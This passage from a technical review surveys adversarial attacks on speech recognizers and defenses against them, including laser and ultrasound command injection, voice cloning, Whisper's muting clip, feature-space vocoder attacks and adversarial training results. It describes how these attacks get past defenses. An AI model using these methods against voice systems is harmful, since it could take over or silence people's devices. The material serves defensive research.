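The microphone responded to light across the whole audible band, so a command sent by laser appears in the electrical signal directly at ordinary speech frequencies, without any ultrasound. A microphone insensitive to ultrasound would still pick up the command, and the cancellation circuit would have nothing to subtract.

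Defenses against lasers don't necessarily stop ultrasound either. Sugawara and colleagues suggest an opaque barrier that blocks straight light beams but lets sound travel around it, and it isn't designed to stop ultrasound, which is also sound. They also suggest comparing the device's microphones, since sound reaches all of them and a narrow beam reaches only one, but they concede that several lasers or a wide beam could defeat this check. They left building and testing these defenses to others. *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023) presents a later detector that checks recordings for traces of laser injection, so it too covers only one entry point.

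### The right words from the wrong speaker

In ultrasound and light attacks, the recognizer correctly transcribes what the microphone registered, but nobody in the room said it. A replayed recording even contains speech that a person once spoke.

An attacker could record the owner saying "unlock the front door" and play it back the next day. The system would transcribe the command correctly, so a defense that restores transcripts would have no word errors to fix, and the share of errors it removes would be undefined. If the defense cleans the audio well, it might even make a crackly replay easier to recognize.

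An attacker who can clone the owner's voice doesn't need a recording of the owner saying the right words. Liu and colleagues describe a voice-conversion system that can imitate a person from five seconds of speech. *BarrierBypass* (2023) points out that an attacker often doesn't need the owner's voice to attack a smart speaker. On the Alexa and Google Assistant speakers that Sugawara and colleagues tested, voice matching was off by default and the devices accepted commands from anyone.

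A voice-command system should refuse a replayed command, which requires knowing who spoke, or whether anyone did. In *An Overview of Vulnerabilities of Voice Controlled Systems*, Gong and Poellabauer (2018) saw this check as a possible route to a universal defense. Every attack they reviewed came from a loudspeaker or another device, so they reasoned that a system that obeyed only live human speech would stop all of them, and unknown attacks as well.

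The laser attack, published a year later, fits their prediction. Sugawara and colleagues expect that an attacker with a laser would struggle to pass a live-speaker check. But the checks available in 2018 were limited. One used a magnetic sensor to recognize loudspeakers but worked only within 10 centimeters, and another required the user to wear a device that senses body vibrations.

The proposal also has a weakness in principle, because an attacker can add sound while the owner is speaking, when a live person is present. *BarrierBypass* cites earlier work in which commands mixing hidden audio with live speech got past state-of-the-art defenses.

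### What a universal defense would have to cover

Abdullah and colleagues require a strong defense to stop any type of attack, using any type of audio, over any medium.

| Dimension | Categories |
|---|---|
| Attack type | Optimization with the model's own gradients; optimization with gradients estimated from queries; signal processing; miscellaneous, including microphone exploits and replay |
| Audio type | Inaudible; noise to a listener; clean, with a hidden command |
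| Medium | Audio file; air; telephone network; others, such as MP3 compression |

That makes 48 combinations, though some are impossible in practice, such as ultrasound over an ordinary phone line. Of the five defenses the review classified, four dealt with miscellaneous attacks played through the air. The fifth, Yang and colleagues' half-recording check, dealt with gradient-based attacks delivered as files. As of 2020, the reviewers knew of no defense against attacks over the telephone network.

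A defense tested against every combination of categories in the review's taxonomy could still miss an attack. The review puts DolphinAttack, which uses ultrasound, and Light Commands, which uses lasers, in the same cell because it classifies both as miscellaneous, inaudible and delivered through the air. A defender could test an ultrasound filter and count that cell as covered without learning whether the system resists lasers.

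Papers that claim a universal defense therefore need to state which attacks it covers. *SUAD* (2025), which studies ultrasonic commands sent through solid objects, calls its defense universal, but the defense covers only inaudible commands that rely on the microphone's distortion.

*MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) describes a much broader defense, a 3D-printed cover for the microphone. Small cavities absorb ultrasound, and a coiled channel amplifies a band of frequencies where attackers often hide adversarial changes, which distorts those changes. The opaque resin blocks light. The researchers tested five adversarial and three ultrasonic attacks on a total of nine phones and smart speakers. At the distances where these attacks normally work, every attempt failed. At closer range, more than 97% of the adversarial attempts and more than 93% of the ultrasonic ones failed. When not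 under attack, the covered devices recognized every test command from synthetic voices and 20 volunteers.

There is less evidence on lasers. Ning and colleagues shone a laser pointer at the cover and found that no light passed through, but they didn't try to inject a command. A complete defense should also let a user's own command get through during an attack, and their scores don't show whether it would.

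The plastic cover combines several defenses, each designed for a known entry point. Its designers acknowledge that an attacker could get around its fixed bands by switching frequencies, and that it remains vulnerable to electromagnetic injection. Gong and Poellabauer had already described one such attack, in which a plugged-in headphone cable acts as an antenna and picks up the command as a radio signal. The cover can't block this command because it never passes through the microphone opening.

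## Why protection against one attack need not cover another

When Liu and colleagues warned that a modified system may fail under an unknown attack, they gave no argument for it. A reasonable one goes like this:

1. Builders fit a complete defense to a specified set of attacks.
2. An unknown attack can produce inputs outside that set, or inputs inside it that training never searched.
3. A low error rate under the attacks used in training does not by itself limit the error rate elsewhere.
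4. The attacker picks whichever input does the most harm.

So the modified system may fail. Every step is open to objections, and most of the evidence for and against comes from image classifiers.

### Every defense assumes something about the attacker

Some complete defenses rely on assumptions about the attack even though they don't look fitted to one. Engineers designed MP3 to make music files smaller, but as a defense it relies on attackers hiding their changes in detail that people can't hear. Carlini and Wagner's louder examples survived MP3 compression.

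A better objection is that adversarial training covers a set of changes rather than a list of attacks. Mądry and colleagues presented this as the main attraction of their method. Their guarantee extends to attacks nobody has invented yet, as long as those attacks stay inside the perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$.

This objection is correct, but it only narrows the first step. The builder still has to choose $\mathcal{S}$, and the training has to cover it. Training can also protect against much less than the builder intended. Nafez and colleagues trained one Polish recognizer only on attacks computed from the public model. Its word error rate was 22.4% under such attacks, but 57.6% when the attacker used a surrogate with the same defense.

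### Can one attack stand in for the rest?

An attack inside the set can succeed only if training missed a weak point. Mądry and colleagues argued that training with projected gradient descent (PGD) misses few. They conjectured, based on their experiment with repeated restarts, that PGD is a "universal" adversary among first-order attacks, which use only the gradient of the loss. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it. By the same reasoning, a weak point matters less if no practical search can find it.

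Their tests fit the conjecture. A network trained on CIFAR10 photographs to resist 7-step PGD kept 50.0% accuracy under that attack, 45.8% under 20-step PGD, and 46.8% under a 30-step attack designed to maximize a different loss function.

A later test supports the same conclusion. Dai and colleagues ran AutoAttack's four attacks in sequence on a network trained with PGD plus an extra penalty, using the same perturbation size as in training. The first attack, an improved PGD, left 51.56% accuracy. The second, which used a different loss, lowered it to 48.84%. The last two didn't lower it further, even though one of them doesn't use gradients.

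For image classifiers, projected gradient descent (PGD) seems to be a good stand-in for other attacks that search the same set of allowed perturbations. This conjecture does not cover perturbations outside that set. When Mądry and colleagues let the attacker slightly exceed the perturbation limit used in training, accuracy on handwritten digits dropped sharply.

### Collapse without leaving the set

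PGD is expensive because each step needs another gradient, so builders look for shortcuts. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves each pixel by the full allowed amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained CIFAR10 networks with several versions of this attack, then tested them against 50-step PGD with the same $\varepsilon$.

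| Attack used in training | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step from a random starting point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of double length from a random starting point | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The PGD test used only perturbations from the set, yet it reduced the accuracy of two of the networks to zero. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. A network that has been fairly robust loses all its robustness to PGD within a couple of passes through the training data, while still resisting the one-step attack.

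Their explanation is that one-step examples are too uniform. A single step from the original image changes each pixel by exactly $+\varepsilon$, $-\varepsilon$ or zero, so the network learns to resist those changes but not the ones in between. They checked this by attacking collapsed networks with PGD. The successful changes tended to lie between zero and the limit, whereas on networks that had not collapsed they lay near the limit. The table also fits this explanation, since a random start puts in-between values into the training data and a step of double length pushes every pixel back to the limit. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the narrow range of directions that a single step explores.

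Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse in finer detail. In one run of plain FGSM training, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one pass through the data. In a rerun with frequent checkpoints, the fall took only 75 batches. The training loss showed no sign of the collapse, and accuracy on clean images rose. Pan also moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed network. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%.

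By the end of training, the gradient at the original image no longer pointed toward changes that would make the network misclassify it, an effect called gradient masking. This made even a three-step attack ineffective. Accuracy under that attack rose to 86%, while accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed. A builder who tested only with the three-step attack would have concluded that training was going well.

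This doesn't refute the conjecture about PGD, since the collapsed networks had never trained on PGD. Mądry and colleagues had themselves found that one-step training gave no robustness to PGD at larger sizes. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found the same problem with a one-step attack other than FGSM, and describes it as overfitting to the weaker attack. A similar but less complete failure can happen with more steps. Dai and colleagues trained a network against a ten-step attack that shifts an image's colors. The network kept 86.62% accuracy under that attack, but only 39.11% when the attack ran for 100 steps.

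Builders can often prevent the collapse. Wong and colleagues stopped training when accuracy under a five-step PGD test suddenly dropped, which preserved 38.86% accuracy for the first network in the table. Pan's method resets the weights to their running average when robustness to ten-step PGD falls too far. It prevented collapse in every run when combined with a modified one-step training method that otherwise collapsed in half its CIFAR10 runs. It does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. *SORA* (2026) still includes plain FGSM as a baseline for testing whether newer methods avoid its collapse.

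Both alarms work because the builder already has a stronger attack to test with, so neither works for an attack that nobody has discovered.

How much this matters for speech is unclear. Sun and colleagues trained their speech recognizer with a one-step method but never attacked it, so their results couldn't have revealed a collapse. Starting from a public pretrained model, as many recognizers do, may help prevent one. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained image model with FGSM and found no collapse below a maximum change of 16 or 24 brightness levels out of 255, depending on which parts of the model it trained. A network trained from scratch collapsed at 8 levels.

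### A model with 100 inputs

We may learn little about one set of attacks from even a perfect search of another. A simple example is a model that multiplies 100 inputs by 100 weights, adds the results, and answers correctly when the total is above zero. Suppose a recording's total is 0.5.

The first attacker has an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.1, so it may change every input by up to 0.1. Its best attack shifts each input by the full 0.1 against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights. The second attacker has an $\ell_1$ limit of 2, so the sizes of its changes may add up to at most 2. Its best attack puts the whole change on the input with the largest absolute weight, which lowers the score by 2 times that absolute weight.

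| Weights | Score after $\ell_\infty$ attack | Score after $\ell_1$ attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on all 100 inputs | 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| 1 on a single input | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 |
| 0.2236 on 20 inputs | 0.5 − 0.447 = 0.053 | 0.5 − 0.447 = 0.053 |

A builder who tested only the $\ell_\infty$ attack would choose the single weight, which loses just 0.1 but is the worst choice against the $\ell_1$ attack. The formulas give the exact worst case in each set, so this difference isn't due to a failure to find the strongest attack.

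Testing with an $\ell_2$ attack wouldn't help a builder choose between the three models. An $\ell_2$ attack lowers the score by its size times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and that root is 1 for all three. At size 0.4, every model keeps a score of 0.1, even though one fails against the $\ell_\infty$ attack and another against the $\ell_1$ attack.

The 20-weight model resists both attacks, but only narrowly. If $k$ inputs share equal weights of $1/\sqrt{k}$, the two attacks lower the score by $0.1\sqrt{k}$ and $2/\sqrt{k}$. The product of these reductions is always 0.2, so making one smaller makes the other larger. The model resists both attacks only when $k$ is between 17 and 24, where both reductions are below 0.5. Researchers have proved related trade-offs for other models.

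A neural network behaves almost linearly for very small changes. Nafez and colleagues use the same rule as an approximation for speech recognizers, with the gradient in place of the weights.

### Bounding the damage from an unknown attack

A natural objection to the example is that builders don't have to accept the single-weight model. If they prefer models whose output changes slowly, protection against one attack might carry over to others. Dai and colleagues formalized this idea as a theorem in 2022.

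They split a model into a feature extractor $h$, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and a final classifier that turns those numbers into an answer. Let $N(x)$ be all the versions of an input $x$ that some attack can produce. The variation is the greatest distance between the features of any two of these versions, averaged over inputs:

$$V(h, N) = \mathbb{E}_{x} \max_{x_1, x_2 \in N(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert_2$$

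Let $S$ be the set used in training and $T$ a larger set that contains it. With $L_S$ and $L_T$ as the expected losses under the worst changes in each, the theorem states that

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h, T)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the largest factor by which the final classifier can stretch a distance between features, and $\rho$ is the most the loss can change per unit change in the classifier's output.

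The worst version of an input in $T$ and the worst in $S$ both lie in $T$, because $T$ contains $S$, so their features are no further apart than the greatest distance within $T$. The classifier multiplies that distance by at most $\sigma$, and the loss multiplies the result by at most $\rho$. Averaging over inputs proves the bound.

The obvious trouble is that $V(h,T)$ depends on the unknown attack. Dai and colleagues therefore ask for an expansion function $s$, which converts variation under the known attack into a limit on variation under the unknown one:

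$$V(h,T) \le s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

This has to hold for every feature extractor the builder might end up with, and $s$ has to shrink to zero as the known variation does. If such a function exists, a builder can tighten the bound by reducing $V(h,S)$, without knowing $T$.

Sometimes no expansion function exists. If $S$ contains only the unaltered input, as in ordinary training, $V(h,S)$ is zero for every model, while $V(h,T)$ can take almost any value. Dai and colleagues proved that a linear expansion function exists between sets defined by norms if the feature extractor is linear and there is a limit on how unevenly it stretches different directions. They have no such proof for neural networks.

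In the 100-input example, with the score as the only feature, their formula gives $s(v) = 20v$. The single-weight model has a variation of 0.2 under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, since its score can move by 0.1 either way, and a variation of 4, exactly 20 times as much, when the attacker may use either attack. For the model with even weights, the variation is 2 in both cases, so the formula's estimate of 40 is 20 times the actual variation.

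### Training with the penalty

The theorem suggests adding the known variation to the training objective as a penalty:

$$\min_{f} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \max_{x' \in S(x_i)} L(f(x'), y_i) + \lambda \max_{x', x'' \in S(x_i)} \lVert h(x') - h(x'') \rVert_2 \right]$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. For the second, PGD searches for the two allowed versions of each input whose features differ most, and training then reduces that difference. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

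Dai and colleagues tested the penalty mainly on image datasets. The table gives accuracy for one network design on CIFAR10. The spatial attack shifts pixels by small distances, which is roughly like changing the timing of speech. In the scores for new attacks, the attacker can use the training attack instead whenever that works better.

| Trained on | Penalty $\lambda$ | Clean | Training attack | Larger $\ell_\infty$ attack | Larger $\ell_2$ attack | Spatial attack | Best attack per image |
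|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | 0 | 88.49% | 66.65% | 6.44% | 34.72% | 0.76% | 0.33% |
| $\ell_2$ | 1 | 85.21% | 67.38% | 13.43% | 40.74% | 34.40% | 11.77% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0 | 82.83% | 47.47% | 28.09% | 24.94% | 4.38% | 2.48% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.5 | 72.91% | 48.84% | 33.69% | 24.38% | 18.62% | 12.59% |

The rows without a penalty strongly support the third step of the argument. One network classified two thirds of images correctly under the attack it was trained against, but fewer than one in a hundred under the spatial attack.

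The penalty helped a lot in some cases, especially against the spatial attack, but hardly changed accuracy under the attack used in training. It didn't help the $\ell_\infty$-trained network against larger $\ell_2$ changes. It also lowered accuracy on clean images, by almost ten points in the last row, and can triple the compute needed for training. Accuracy against the best attack was still only 12%, so the penalty isn't a general defense against unknown attacks.

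The researchers also added the penalty to perceptual adversarial training, which defines $S$ by a learned measure of how different two images look. With a small limit on visible difference, the penalty raised accuracy under the best of four other attacks from 2.1% to 24.9%. With a limit twice as large, accuracy was already 27.8% without the penalty, which added only one point. The larger perceptual set probably covered much of what the other attacks could do, leaving less for the penalty to improve.

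### When the bound is informative

A bound on loss is useful only if it rules out bad performance. With ten classes, a model that gives every class the same probability has a cross-entropy loss of about 2.30. If the bound is higher than that, it doesn't guarantee that the model beats guessing.

Dai and colleagues estimated the slope of the expansion function from 315 saved versions of their networks and used it to predict losses under new attacks. The first three rows below are for networks trained on $\ell_\infty$ changes, and the last is for one trained on $\ell_2$ changes.

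| New attack | Penalty? | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, double size | No | 12.85 | 2.44 |
| $\ell_\infty$, double size | Yes | 3.64 | 1.76 |
| Spatial | Yes | 3.05 | 2.11 |
| $\ell_2$, double size | Yes | 1.16 | 1.51 |

The researchers published twelve such predictions. Only two were below 2.30, both for $\ell_2$ attacks at twice the training size, and both were lower than the actual loss. A valid upper bound can't be lower than the actual loss, so the predictions are estimates rather than guarantees. They also warn that the bounds can be quite loose and may predict losses poorly.

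The bound is most informative when the model's features vary little and the unknown set isn't much larger than the known one. Dai and colleagues also proved a tighter version, which replaces the variation with the distance from the worst point in $T$ to the nearest point in $S$, again measured between features. Unlike the first version, it falls to zero when the two sets are the same. In the 100-input example, if the loss is the negative of the score, the tighter version is exact, giving 1.9 for the single weight and 0 for the even weights. But calculating it requires knowing $T$.

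Neither version helps much against attacks through a new entry point. A laser can make the microphone register any sentence, so $T$ would have to include recordings with completely different words. A model with low variation over that set would have similar features for "turn off the kitchen light" and "unlock the front door", so it couldn't tell the two commands apart.

The 2025 analysis by Dai and colleagues includes a bound that also covers pairs such as $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks, where neither set contains the other. The bound adds how far each attack can move the model's output from its output on the clean input, plus a term for the error from using a limited sample. For a loss that never exceeds 1, measured on 10,000 examples at 95% confidence, this term is only about 0.014. The builder can't compute the bound in advance because it depends on how far the unknown attack can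 move the output.

The penalty based on this result worked better. An $\ell_2$-trained CIFAR10 network classified 69.7% of images correctly under the attack it was trained on and 2.08% under a spatial attack. With the penalty, the figures were 69.84% and 48.23%, and clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. At least for images, a builder can apparently prepare to some extent for an unknown attack.

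### How free is the attacker?

The last step of the argument assumes that the attacker picks the worst point in the set, and the CIFAR10 results show how much this lowers accuracy. The $\ell_\infty$-trained network without a penalty classified 4.38% of images correctly under the spatial attack, the most damaging single attack. When the attacker could pick a different attack for each image, accuracy fell to 2.48%. Average accuracy across the attacks would be much higher, but it would measure performance against an attacker who chooses at random.

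Real attackers are more limited than this, especially against speech systems. They may have to play their audio through a cheap loudspeaker in an unfamiliar room, to a recognizer whose weights they have never seen.

Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, found severe physical limits on attacks played through the air. Protopopov had full access to the recognizer and tried to make it output an exact phrase. The audio was optimized for real rooms using more than 700 simulated ones, random time shifts, and the limited frequency range of speakers and microphones. The best version took 11.5 hours to compute and produced the exact phrase in four of ten playbacks through a portable speaker. Without the room simulation, every playback failed. Listeners would still have noticed the attack as noise, and Protopopov abandoned attempts to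 hide it better because they took too much computing.

An attack is easier when it only has to spoil the transcript, as in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026). The researchers played 100 altered recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them again with smartphones. The word error rate was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for clean recordings played the same way. They used one indoor setup and left other rooms, distances and noise levels for future work.

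Hiding a model offers limited protection. Attacks that Nafez and colleagues computed on public recognizers still worked on private versions fine-tuned on as much as 1,000 hours of speech. Hiding the model probably hinders attackers more when they have no related public model, because attacks rarely transferred between unrelated speech recognizers in tests by Abdullah and colleagues.

The fourth step is too strong if it means that attackers always find the worst input. They need only one that is bad enough, and they can often try again. If each playback of Protopopov's attack had an independent 40% chance of success, at least one of five playbacks would succeed about 92% of the time. That figure is rough, because the 40% comes from only ten playbacks. An attacker who can submit an audio file directly avoids the loudspeaker and the room.

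Physical limits restrict the inputs that today's attackers can deliver, so a builder may be tempted to train a defense only against those. A new entry point, such as a laser, then lets attackers deliver inputs that the training didn't cover.

### Possible, but not certain

The argument shows that the failure described in the warning is possible. As the single-weight model proves by example, a defense can perform well on the set of attacks it was fitted to and fail completely on another. Ruling out such failure requires a further assumption, either about which attacks can occur or about how the model behaves outside its training set.

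The argument doesn't establish that any particular defense will fail. The 20-weight model withstands an attack that its builder might never have considered, and the penalized image networks kept part of their accuracy under attacks not used in training. The argument also doesn't support the survey's stronger claim about most complete defenses, because it can't show how often they fail.

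## How defended speech recognizers fare against new attacks

Speech researchers have run few experiments on how defended recognizers cope with attacks their builders hadn't prepared for. In the starkest result, from June 2026, adversarial training cut a recognizer's word error rate from 99.5% to 6.1% under one attack, but only from 75.4% to 71.3% under a new kind of attack. Other tests found smaller gaps in protection, and one new attack hardly affected a popular recognizer that had no defense.

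### Early doubts about adversarial training

In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues argued that adversarial training was poorly suited to speech recognition. Besides the problem with signal-processing attacks, they expected it to make recognizers less accurate on ordinary speech, which would annoy users of products like Siri and Alexa and cost the vendors money. They saw little danger in the gradient-based attacks that such training addresses, since these rarely transferred between recognizers and attackers seldom have a commercial system's weights. Their experiments tested transfer, but they did not test their claims about adversarial training.

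Defending the recognizers reduced their accuracy by a tolerable amount, about one extra error per hundred words in the 2026 tests on English described below.

Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) raised a different objection in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*. They wrote that adversarial training can be susceptible to attack algorithms and threat models it didn't include, so they chose two defenses that need no information about the attack. One adds random noise to the incoming audio. The other is a vocoder, a neural network that generates a new waveform from a compact record of the sound's energy at each frequency. They used both with a recognizer trained on noisy speech.

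The table gives WER for the Espresso recognizer on 100 recordings. Brackets show the share of attack-caused error that each defense removed. The first two attacks are one-step FGSM and multi-step PGD, both with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.01. The third is a targeted attack that places its changes where the speech masks them.

| Attack | No defense | Added noise | Vocoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 5.6% | 5.2% |
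| FGSM | 65.3% | 16.4% (80%) | 7.7% (95%) |
| PGD | 22.6% | 15.9% (37%) | 7.4% (84%) |
| Targeted | 102.6% | 98.7% (4%) | 15.8% (88%) |

Added noise removed 80% of the damage from one attack but only 4% from another, although the researchers had trained the defense on neither. Even a defense that doesn't use the details of attacks can be much more effective against some than others. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the targeted attack could begin its search with much larger changes. The PGD row may also make the recognizer look more robust than it is. PGD is normally stronger than FGSM, and it became the stronger attack when the researchers retrained Espresso without label smoothing, a common technique that assigns slightly less than full probability to the correct answers during training.

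The vocoder did far better, but only when the attacker didn't account for it. On a second recognizer, DeepSpeech 2, the targeted attack resulted in a WER of 37.2% with the vocoder and 102.4% with no defense. When the attacker computed gradients through the vocoder and the recognizer together, WER rose to 97.6%. The attack still didn't produce the chosen phrase, so it would not have unlocked a front door, but the user's own command would have been lost.

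### Can varied training data replace a defense?

Whisper was trained on about 680,000 hours of speech recorded in many different conditions, and it handles background noise unusually well. It might also resist attacks it has not encountered before. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, compared Whisper-small with a recognizer of similar design trained only on audiobooks.

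With random noise as loud as the speech, Whisper-small had a WER of 52.0% and the audiobook recognizer 89.1%. Under PGD, with added noise about 3,000 times weaker than the speech, their WERs were 75.4% and 75.9%. Varied training data helped a lot against random noise but made no real difference against PGD. Larger versions of Whisper did better, though even the largest had a WER of 45.3% under this attack.

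Olivier and Raj also defended a smaller version, Whisper-base, by adding random noise to its input. The noise reduced WER under the same attack from 90.3% to 35.6%, but raised WER on clean speech from 3.4% to 9.6%.

Multilingual versions of Whisper have a second weak point, because they guess the language of a recording before they transcribe it. An attack on only that guess pushed the word error rate (WER) above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, using even fainter noise. One precomputed noise, which an attacker could add to any recording, raised WER by 20 to 40 percentage points across the languages tested. A developer who prepared only for attacks on the transcript could easily overlook the language detector.

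### A burst of static that silences Whisper

*Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses another feature of the same recognizer, the special marker Whisper outputs when it has finished a transcript. A 0.64-second sound placed before someone's speech makes Whisper output that marker first. The transcript is then empty, so every spoken word counts as missing.

For each of eight versions of Whisper, Raina and colleagues computed a single audio clip that stops it from transcribing nearly any speech. They tested the clips on recordings they hadn't used in the search, and between 97.8% and 99.7% of these produced no transcript. Most of the recordings that Whisper still transcribed were unusually long. Random clips of the same length had no effect. The computed clips probably sound like faint static to a listener.

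The muting attack leaves the speech itself untouched, so it falls outside a perturbation set that allows only small changes to the spoken samples. But it still works by adding sound, and that sound is quite fragile. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025), a study of related attacks, suggested that a low-pass filter might be an effective defense.

### Altering the speech instead of adding noise

The June 2026 study, *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, presents an attack that adds no separate sound to the recording. A public speech model first converts the clean recording into features, lists of numbers that describe each short stretch of speech. The attacker shifts those features slightly, in whatever way most reduces the probability of the correct transcript. A vocoder then generates a new recording from the shifted features:

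$$x_{\text{adv}} = V\big(E(x) + \delta\big)$$

$E$ is the speech model, $V$ is the vocoder, and $\delta$ is now a change to the features. A limit on $\delta$ keeps the content recognizable to people, and a penalty discourages jitter and unnatural high frequencies.

The resulting recording can differ from the original at almost every sample while sounding much the same, just as a short delay changes every sample of a tone. An $\ell_\infty$ limit small enough for adversarial training would probably exclude nearly all such recordings, so training on faint added noise would not expose the recognizer to them.

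The researchers used this feature attack and five older ones to make adversarial recordings against undefended Whisper-small, then gave the same recordings to eight defended versions. Four of these were adversarially trained in different ways. The other four process the audio before recognition. For example, WaveGuard applies signal transformations, and AudioPure uses a generative model to remove the attacker's changes.

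The five older attacks include PGD and two related attacks, MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM, designed to transfer better between models. The other two are the muting attack and SlothSpeech, a denial-of-service attack. The table shows WER in percent for English audiobook recordings.

| Defense | No attack | PGD | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM | SlothSpeech | Muting | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 61.06 | 77.65 | 78.84 | 39.50 | 99.52 | 75.43 |
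| *Adversarial training* | | | | | | | |
| Cross-entropy | 5.72 | 8.69 | 16.20 | 30.29 | 9.38 | 6.11 | 71.26 |
| Decoding trajectory | 5.70 | 8.13 | 16.98 | 30.91 | 8.71 | 6.09 | 67.23 |
| Dynamic margin weighting | 5.86 | 9.61 | 16.86 | 34.48 | 9.26 | 5.94 | 70.61 |
| Translation-invariant | 5.81 | 9.80 | 16.85 | 39.14 | 9.38 | 6.04 | 70.63 |
| *Processing the audio* | | | | | | | |
| Low-pass filter | 6.45 | 16.28 | 39.24 | 42.04 | 14.88 | 7.52 | 68.39 |
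| WaveGuard | 6.76 | 15.47 | 32.25 | 55.36 | 14.98 | 7.62 | 57.03 |
| AudioPure | 6.17 | 8.38 | 27.33 | 42.38 | 8.70 | 6.80 | 70.86 |
| PVP Vote | 4.80 | 45.62 | 76.11 | 78.34 | 28.47 | 79.52 | 78.60 |

Cross-entropy training removed nearly all of the error caused by the muting attack (98.6%) but little of the error caused by the feature attack (5.9%). The training also raised the error rate on clean speech from 4.75% to 5.72%, and these shares count that increase against it. Subtracting each system's own clean error instead gives 99.6% and 7.3%.

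The muting attack shows the largest contrast with the feature attack, but MI-FGSM is a fairer comparison because it damaged the undefended recognizer about as much as the feature attack did. The same training removed 84% of the error from MI-FGSM. Greater distortion doesn't explain the difference either, because the feature attack scored higher than MI-FGSM, and close to clean speech, on three software measures of audio quality.

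None of the other defenses handled the feature attack well. WaveGuard did best, but its WER was still 57.03%. With PVP Vote, the recognizer did slightly worse than with no defense.

### Is the speech still intelligible?

Resynthesizing the speech with a vocoder could garble it by itself, in which case the recordings wouldn't be adversarial examples. To check, the researchers ran the same process without the part that drives the recognizer away from the correct transcript. The word error rate was then 6.6%, not far above the 4.75% for clean recordings, so the vocoder causes few of the errors seen in the attack.

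People could also still understand the attacked recordings. In a listening study, ten volunteers transcribed them with a WER of 5.47% and judged 86% of the pairs of clean and attacked recordings indistinguishable. The group was small, but the gap between 5% for people and around 70% for the defended recognizers is too wide for that to matter much.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* doesn't mention any defense in its loudspeaker test, which used the voices of only three people. The word error rate of 78.23% in that test shows that the altered speech can still cause recognition errors after being played in a room, but not that it would defeat an adversarially trained recognizer there.

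The attack also worked on recognizers other than Whisper-small, though less strongly. WER was 52.96% on undefended Whisper-large and 39.80% on HuBERT, which has a quite different design. WER stayed above 30% on HuBERT with every defense.

### What the comparison leaves open

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* doesn't specify which attacks supplied the examples for adversarial training, though its appendix details the settings for the attacks used in testing. The feature attack was almost certainly unknown to the defenses, since the study introduced it and describes the defenses as built for changes to the waveform. PGD may have been a known attack and the muting clip an unknown one. If PGD was known, the generalization gap for cross-entropy training is 62.6 percentage points.

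The low error rates under the older attacks may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the defense, because the researchers computed every attack on the undefended recognizer. An attacker with the defended model's weights could run PGD directly on it and would probably raise the error rate far above the 8.69% in the table. The feature attack worked without this advantage, so its 71.26% is more likely to understate the danger than to exaggerate it.

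The muting result may have another explanation. Raina and colleagues fitted each clip to one version of Whisper, and any further training changes the weights that the clip depends on. A recognizer with the same amount of extra training on clean speech might also have stopped responding to the clip, but the comparison doesn't include one. The clip does seem fragile, since a plain low-pass filter brought WER down to 7.52%, as one would expect from *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*.

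The researchers repeated the experiment in Mandarin, where they counted wrong characters instead of wrong words. These are the error rates in percent.

| Defense | No attack | PGD | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM | SlothSpeech | Muting | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.29 | 69.01 | 79.87 | 80.36 | 53.11 | 94.47 | 72.25 |
| *Adversarial training* | | | | | | | |
| Cross-entropy | 5.51 | 15.08 | 23.29 | 31.26 | 14.33 | 5.93 | 66.57 |
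| Decoding trajectory | 5.87 | 14.86 | 23.72 | 31.90 | 11.26 | 6.05 | 66.10 |
| Dynamic margin weighting | 5.66 | 15.19 | 28.33 | 35.58 | 8.43 | 5.87 | 66.07 |
| Translation-invariant | 5.22 | 17.39 | 23.25 | 40.39 | 9.82 | 5.41 | 65.49 |
| *Processing the audio* | | | | | | | |
| Low-pass filter | 10.03 | 26.30 | 51.71 | 43.38 | 36.04 | 6.74 | 72.10 |
| WaveGuard | 7.74 | 12.67 | 59.45 | 57.13 | 31.92 | 6.89 | 70.34 |
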